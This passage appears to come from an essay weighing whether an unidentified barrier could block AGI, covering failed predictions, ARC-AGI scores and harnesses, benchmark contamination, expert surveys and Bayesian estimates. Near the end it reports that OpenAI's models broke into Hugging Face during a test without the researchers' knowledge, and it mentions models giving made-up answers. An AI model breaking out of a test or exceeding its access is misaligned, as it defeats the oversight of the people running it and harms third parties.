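The British mathematician James Lighthill was also an outsider to AI. In a 1973 report for the body that funded British science, he concluded that no part of the field had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, the same growth in the number of possibilities that makes it hopeless to check every round trip through thirty towns. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are roughly 35¹⁰, or 2.8 quadrillion, ways to play the next five moves on each side. Programs that worked well in a small artificial world therefore failed when researchers added more objects or possible actions.

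Lighthill had identified a real problem, and British funding for AI fell sharply after his report. He knew that programs could search less if people gave them good guidance about which options to ignore, but he didn't foresee how well programs would learn to do this for themselves. Go has far more legal moves than chess, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by using neural networks to pick out a few promising moves and evaluate the positions they led to. The combinatorial explosion remains, but a program can avoid most of it by learning which options to search.

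### LeCun's table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that there were things no language model would learn from text. His example was that if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it.

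GPT-4 answered this question and others like it correctly in March 2023. LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone had written the fact down explicitly. But people have written a lot about plates on trays, luggage on trolleys and passengers on trains, and a model can work out the answer from what these cases have in common. Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake when he assumed that a machine would have to be given each fact separately.

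Having read the interview wouldn't explain why later models also answer correctly when the object is a sleeping cat and someone drags the rug. LeCun still thinks that language models understand the physical world too poorly to become generally intelligent. One failed example doesn't settle that question, but it does show that illustrating a general limit with a single question is risky.

### Marcus's wall

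In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, Gary Marcus argued that neural networks work best when rough answers are good enough, that making them larger was not giving them real comprehension, and that they kept producing false or dangerous statements. He recommended combining them with older methods that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

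The title allows two readings of the wall, so Marcus's critics and supporters can each claim that events proved them right. If it meant that progress would stop, the prediction was badly timed. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 the next month, released ChatGPT in November and followed it with GPT-4 in March 2023. If it meant that larger networks would continue to produce fabricated information, the prediction has held up much better, since they still do. Some of the strongest current systems also write and run ordinary programs or check their proofs in Lean, which is close to what Marcus recommended.

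Marcus made a clearer prediction two months later, when he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 about what AI would be able to do in 2029. He listed five tasks:

- watch a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check

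Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three of the tasks. Systems can already do the last task for many proofs, though he asked for arbitrary ones. The cooking task looks much further off. Because he fixed the tasks and the date in advance, people will be able to judge this prediction with far less argument.

### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested several of them on puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127 and ten take 1,023.

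The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the correct method hardly helped. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites these results to support the claim that machines can't cope with sequences that weren't in their training data.

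Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, listing an AI model as his co-author. He pointed out that Apple had marked the models down for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He also argued that the longest answers exceeded the models' limit of around 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, the fifteen-disk puzzle takes roughly 330,000. When he asked models for a program that would print the moves, they wrote correct ones. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

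The space limit can't explain all the failures, because models were already failing at ten disks, which takes only about 10,000 tokens. Accumulated small errors may explain more. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish seven disks without a mistake about 28% of the time, but ten disks only about once in 30,000 attempts. On a graph, this drop looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is just as accurate on each move.

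A Spanish team repeated some of Apple's tests in July 2025. Models solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the team removed the impossible ones, but they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks. In November, researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas used a language model to solve it with twenty disks, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They gave the model the general method, asked for only one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several attempts. Apple had found a real weakness in models that work alone through a long task, but a fairly simple arrangement around the model overcame it on this puzzle.

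### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The AI researcher François Chollet thought most tests rewarded memory or practice, so in 2019 he introduced a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds.

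*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) recounts how programs have done on the puzzles. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. For years, making language models larger hardly helped. In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5% by retraining itself on each puzzle's examples before answering. That December OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 76% and 88%, depending on how much computing it used. Chollet had been right that the language models of 2019 to 2023 lacked something, but by the end of 2024 researchers had found ways to add it.

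ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a winning score of 24.03% in the 2025 contest, which limited how much computing power teams could use. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 had scored over 90% on both sets of puzzles by July 2026.

These scores may overstate how general the models are. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether o3's success was evidence of intelligence or of a weakness in the test, and its subtitle says that o3 is not AGI. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network, trained only on ARC puzzles, that solved about 76% of the public set but can't do anything else. This shows that a system can do well on these puzzles without being general, but not that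 the large models did so in the same way.

Some of the large models had clearly been trained on such puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's standard code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones were no longer very new.

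### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players get no instructions. They have to press keys or click on cells to see what happens, guess the goal, and reach it through several levels.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions for a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine scores about (*h*/*a*)² on that level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. So when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that every person can.

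The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 at release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives lower figures from March, when the foundation compared models with the second-best person on each game instead of a more typical one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% the same month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

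A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The model could still see its past actions and some short notes, but the harness deleted the oldest ones once the record passed 175,000 characters. That is about 42 pictures of the game, at one character for each of a picture's 4,096 cells. When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

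*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC Prize's tests of Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The two best-known scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large at the same setting, where Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

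Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those numbers came from different harnesses. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a very large improvement in two months.

The higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players didn't forget their thoughts after every move. It also came from general settings that any customer can use. Chollet had said in July that such settings were acceptable, but that a harness built for the test was not. Purpose-built harnesses can be very misleading. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

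Using the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even on games that AI could finish, but that expectation held for only about six months. On its launch page, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

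ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most human work lacks. ARC Prize had already announced at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, though this leaves open what would.

### Are the benchmarks contaminated?

Landgrebe and Smith think rising benchmark scores are weak evidence of general intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that models do well on tests largely because their training data include the questions, a problem known as contamination. In one experiment they cite, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to do without having seen the test.

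Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering on real problems from public programming projects. A model passes if its fix satisfies the project's own automatic checks. The best models scored around 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting the results. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including checks that rejected correct fixes. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

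Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while checks that reject correct repairs lower it. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't show that the models' true ability was lower. Landgrebe and Smith also mention SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to prevent leaks, on which leading models scored only about 23% at its release. They concede that its tasks are longer and harder, which explains part of the drop.

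Contamination is a less convincing explanation for the results on ARC-AGI-3, because the scored games are private and the foundation deliberately made them different from the public ones. Developers could still have trained their models on many invented games of the same general type, which might account for part of the improvement. But a model that masters unfamiliar games by practising on others has learned something that carries over to new cases, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that machines can do this.

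Tasks outside benchmarks provide further evidence that leaked test answers do not fully explain AI models' results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. AI models have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so those proofs could not have leaked into their training data.

The evidence from ordinary work is more mixed. In an early 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, even though they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now several generations old. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-generated code for high error rates and outages, but they grant in a footnote that language models are very effective for programming if people review the output carefully.

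They also accept that the faults in benchmarks don't support their own conclusion. A bad test doesn't show whether an ability is present or absent.

### What AI still does badly

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence of a weakness, because the model scored more than a third lower when it had to rely on its own notes. People depend on similar notes when they take over a colleague's project or return to a project after a holiday. Good software can hide the problem by preserving the model's reasoning, but only within limits, because a summary always leaves something out. Models also still struggle to retain what they learn from experience after their training ends.

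Long tasks remain unreliable for the reason the Tower of Hanoi illustrates. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In its 2025 study, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, they would be about a third as long. An employer who needs work to be right nearly every time can therefore delegate only much shorter tasks than the headline figures, which use the 50% success rate, suggest. Task lengths have grown quickly, so this limit is not fixed.

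Models also still make things up. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that when Astra didn't give the right answer on a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong one 51% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. This hallucination rate was 92% for the previous model. A careful human expert would do much better than Astra. Astra was also worse than its predecessor at some tasks, including customer support for a bank and reasoning about very long texts.

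Cost can be a limit too. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on Astra's best run, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. It had paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they finished. The price of a given level of AI ability has usually fallen fast, so this limit may not last long.

Nobody has proved that any of these weaknesses must persist. The predictions in the table below failed most often when people assumed that every possible method would share a fault of current methods.

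| Claim | Date | Stated reason | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel: no program will work out the meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen" | 1960 | It needs knowledge of the world that nobody can supply | True for about half a century, then false |
| Minsky and Papert: extending perceptrons to many layers is probably sterile | 1969 | No reason to expect the virtues of one layer to carry over | False; their theorems about simpler networks stand |
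| Dreyfus: programs built from explicit rules will not match human intelligence | 1972 | Human skill and common sense don't consist of rules | Right about hand-written rules; learning systems avoid much of the problem |
| Lighthill: AI methods will not scale up from toy problems | 1973 | Combinatorial explosion | Right about the methods of the time; learned judgement now cuts the search |
| LeCun: no language model will learn that an object moves with a pushed table | 2022 | No text explains it | False by March 2023 |
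| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | 2022 | Larger networks gain neither comprehension nor reliability | Progress continued; unreliability remains |
| Shojaee and colleagues: reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain size | 2025 | Models don't carry out exact procedures consistently | Partly due to flawed tests; a voting system made over a million correct moves |
| ARC Prize: AI will need more actions than people to master new games | 2026 | AI would need more exploration | False within six months, given a harness that preserves reasoning |

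## How much probability should an unidentified barrier get?

One of AI's remaining weaknesses could be the first sign of a permanent obstacle, though nobody can say which. We have to estimate the probability of such an obstacle without being able to describe it.

### A principle that forbids AGI but allows brains

In *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, a LessWrong discussion from years before ChatGPT, a commenter argued that impossibility "doesn't occur in isolation". People usually learn that something is impossible by finding a principle that rules it out, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. The commenter asked what principle could rule out strong AI (an older term for roughly the same thing as AGI) and still allow brains and computers.

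A principle that rules out artificial general intelligence would have to be much narrower today, because it must now allow machines that hold conversations, write working programs, prove new theorems and master unfamiliar games. It could still forbid improvements that are mostly a matter of degree, such as remembering lessons from months of work or making fewer mistakes in long tasks. A law of physics might limit memory or accuracy, but the limit would have to sit above what machines do now and below what people do, and apply only to machines. Aaronson asked sceptics of quantum computing for a similar dividing line.

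Mathematics does contain narrow principles. Schoolchildren learn a formula for equations containing *x*². Gerolamo Cardano published methods for *x*³ and *x*⁴ in 1545, and mathematicians spent most of the next three centuries looking for one for *x*⁵. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every *x*⁵ equation. There was little sign of this limit in the solutions for lower powers. But such equations can still be solved numerically. A pocket calculator can find that *x* is about 1.1673 in *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0, although no combination of arithmetic and roots gives the exact value. A similarly narrow barrier to artificial general intelligence might also leave another way to do the work.

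The demand for a principle has less force when the barrier is practical. No law of nature forbids a railway tunnel under the Atlantic, but nobody has built one because it would cost too much. Several of the barriers proposed in the LessWrong discussion are practical ones. One commenter suggested that building AGI takes advanced tools, and that making those tools takes more understanding than human brains can reach. Another suggested that general intelligence is only a "bundle of hacks" that evolution piled up. If so, people might never untangle it. A third half remembered a well-known experiment from the 1990s in which a computer evolved a circuit to tell two sounds apart. Some of the circuit's components seemed to do nothing, yet it failed without them, and the design did not carry over to other chips.

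The replies in the discussion are fairly good. AGI only has to be about as versatile as people, so if human intelligence is a bundle of tricks, a machine can have its own bundle. Brains are also sturdier than the evolved circuit, since every child inherits a mix of two parents' genes and usually still has a working brain. Since the discussion, engineers have also built language models without understanding in detail how the finished models work, so a limit on what people can understand need not limit what they can build.

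One commenter compared reverse-engineering the brain to solving an NP problem, which is like looking for a needle in a haystack. Another replied that it is more like already having a machine that finds needles and needing to build a second one. The second comparison is better, although the brain has 86 billion neurons and could still take a very long time to copy.

### Surprises and mistaken arguments

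A sceptic can make a reasonable case for a barrier without naming the principle behind it, starting with how often things fail unexpectedly after long success. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a short search program in Java's standard libraries that worked for nine years before anyone noticed that it failed on very large lists. To find the middle of a list, the program added the positions of the two ends and halved the result. On lists of more than about a billion items, the sum could exceed the largest number the program could store, and it came out negative. Nobody had tested the program on lists that long. The failure was unexpected, but it was not much of a barrier, because changing one line fixed it.

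The sceptic can add that nobody has a theory of general intelligence. Once physicists had measured how many neutrons fission releases, they could work out whether a chain reaction would run. AI researchers have no comparable number to measure, so their reports of seeing no obstacle are weaker evidence that none exists than they would be in a field where people know what an obstacle would look like.

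The arguments for the possibility of AGI could also contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg were writing about catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, but their reasoning applies to any confident argument. Suppose an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. That is its probability only if the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

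P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance in that case, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

Flaws in published research are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Philosophical arguments about what machines can do get much less checking than these papers do.

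Now let *X* be the existence of a barrier. Someone might think that the argument from the brain, if sound, leaves a barrier only a 0.1% chance. Suppose the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and that a barrier would then have a 30% chance. The total is

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6%, sixteen times the original figure. It is therefore hard to justify being 99.9% sure that no barrier exists.

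The same formula gives little support to anyone who thinks a barrier is likely, because doubts about an argument can raise a tiny probability to a small one but hardly change an estimate that is already 20%. The formula also applies to claims that AGI is impossible. A reader who is 90% sure that Landgrebe and Smith are right, and gives AGI a 50% chance if they are wrong, should give it a 5% chance overall. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. The brain and recent AI progress are partly independent reasons to expect AGI, but neither shows what resources the remaining abilities will require.

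The blogger Scott Alexander leaves room for this kind of doubt in *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The obstacles he thinks could delay it include a shortage of training data at the top of the human range, poor long-term memory, and a shortage of computing power around 2028. He allows for dates after 2045 mainly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

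### An update on invented numbers

Progress toward AGI should change the probability of a barrier, and Bayes' rule determines by how much. Suppose reaching AGI takes ten steps, and there is a 20% chance that a barrier blocks one of them, with each step equally likely. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 200 would have a barrier, 20 at each step, and 800 would have none.

Suppose researchers have passed seven steps. We can't be in any of the 140 worlds with a barrier at one of those steps. That leaves 60 worlds with a barrier and 800 without, so the probability of a barrier is now

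60 / (60 + 800) ≈ 7%.

Someone else might also start at 20% but put nine-tenths of that on the last three steps. Then 180 of the 200 barriers are at those steps, and passing the first seven steps rules out only 20 worlds. Her probability falls to 180 / 980, or about 18%.

| Steps passed | Barrier equally likely at every step | Nine-tenths of the weight on the last three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
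| 7 | 7% | 18% |
| 8 | 5% | 13% |
| 9 | 2% | 7% |

Both people followed the rule correctly. The second learned very little from seven successes, but she has to change her mind quickly if the eighth and ninth steps go well.

A delay would raise the probabilities, though not by much. Suppose work on the eighth step stalls for ten years, and that bad luck would cause such a stall a quarter of the time if there were no barrier at that step. The probability of a barrier in the first column would then rise from 7% to about 13%.

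The starting probability also matters. Someone who began 90% sure of a barrier, and thought it equally likely to be at any of the ten steps, would still be 73% sure after seven steps without finding one.

In real research, nobody knows how many steps remain. Each time a machine passes one, a sceptic can therefore shift the probability of a barrier to later steps without ever lowering her overall estimate, which isn't a Bayesian update. Marcus avoided this by naming his five tasks and a date in advance.

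These differences help to explain why the two sides disagree about the same results. Optimists tend to treat the steps as alike, so they think each success makes the next more likely. Sceptics think researchers did the easy parts first and that benchmarks favour whatever is easy to score. Their argument has some merit, but earlier sceptics pointed to translation, ordinary conversation and common sense, where a barrier no longer seems likely.

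Forecasters can agree about the next few steps and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI examined forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did only slightly worse than people who expected it later, and the difference could easily have been luck. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar pattern in interviews with 25 leading researchers. Most expected AI agents to get better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI research itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were.

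### Never, not this century, or not by current methods

People often cite expert surveys in arguments about a barrier, but the surveys measure different beliefs. The belief that AGI will never exist is much stronger than the belief that it won't exist by 2100. Someone who thinks current methods won't produce AGI can still expect it in ten years.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 103 people who had worked on AI papers answered a poll by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. Four of them (3.9%) thought AGI could not be achieved, 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental discovery, and 22.3% thought it already existed. The sample is small, and the share of people who call AGI impossible is not the probability that it is, since the other 99 might each give a barrier a 10% chance.

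The best-known figure in this debate comes from a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to TechSpot, 76% of 475 respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 67% of them worked mainly in academia. The result concerns only the methods of the time, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that experts don't expect AGI at all. Developers have since made great progress with models that reason at length, and respondents might disagree about whether that counts as scaling up an old approach or as a new one. The report's chapter on robots and other machines that act in the physical world finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building ones that match or exceed people (AAAI, 2025).

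Prominent critics of language models also distinguish the limits of current systems from a barrier to AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and that LeCun said language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. LeCun wants a completely different approach, so he presumably doesn't expect every approach to fail.

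*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the most useful survey on whether AGI will fail to arrive this century. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's own panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, so the two answers together give roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

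The remaining 20% covers any unknown barrier that lasts until 2100, but also war, legal bans, a long but steady delay, and a panel that can't agree on what it sees. An expert who gives this answer therefore can't consistently think such a barrier is much more likely than 20%.

In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and reported the answers as if they were probabilities. The blogger titotal explained the mistake. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even though she is also certain that most will choose something else. The institute corrected its report. Its 2026 question about AGI does ask for a probability, but of an agreement rather than of AGI itself.

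AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the next one, which researchers answered in December 2024. In the first survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest. But when the latest survey asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the change of wording moved the date by 56 years, far more than the 19 years it had moved over eight years of progress.

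These surveys measure "never" especially badly. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then had to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps took judgement. AI Impacts has usually fitted curves that always reach 100% eventually, which gives no probability to AGI being impossible. Its questions also ask people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which excludes wars and bans, while the Forecasting Research Institute's question allows for them.

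Survey results also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it. But Portfolio notes that the latest AI Impacts survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times smaller when they answered as "1 in *X*". Although the question was about extinction, the result is a good reason not to care much whether someone gives an unknown barrier 2% or 5%.

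### Preparing for AGI that might not come

A small or moderate chance of a barrier makes little difference to whether preparing for AGI is worthwhile. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion, would prevent $10 billion of expected damage if AGI arrives, and is useless if a barrier prevents AGI. A 20% chance of a barrier lowers the expected benefit from $10 billion to $8 billion. The programme is worth paying for if the chance of a barrier is below 90%, so a 20% chance is not a good reason to cancel it.

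*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the precautionary view by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The paper argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence we should need to take it seriously. The obvious objection is that this would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster bad enough to outweigh its tiny probability. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

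The median respondent in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who overstated this as about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". As Portfolio points out, the question also covered outcomes in which people survive. The possibility of an unidentified barrier doesn't make the risk negligible. Someone who thought the respondents had ignored that possibility, and so reduced their 10% by a fifth, would still be left with 8%.

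People can prioritise present harms without believing in a barrier. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which we shouldn't waste on unlikely future scenarios. According to TVW, some sceptics also worry that talk of doom will produce rules that favour the largest companies. LeCun considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because he expects people to get most of their information through AI. These harms don't depend on whether AGI is possible. Money spent on them also helps people we can already identify, and we can more easily tell whether the spending worked.

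This argument is strongest when the two causes compete for the same money or political attention, which they don't always do. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which MIT researchers and others asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, including false information, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends, and five with affordable precautions. The study set a fairly low bar for catastrophe, since $100 billion in losses, about the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was enough. But many of these risks come from AI that already exists, so precautions against them would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

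The same is true of better control over AI agents. Insider.gr, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Stronger isolation and closer monitoring would have been useful then, whether or not a barrier eventually prevents AGI.

The chance of a barrier matters more for measures that require large sacrifices and make sense only if AGI is coming. Halting AGI research is the clearest case, because if a barrier exists, a halt gives up useful technology to avoid a machine that nobody could have built. TechSpot reports that about 70% of researchers in the AAAI survey opposed stopping AGI research, while 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.
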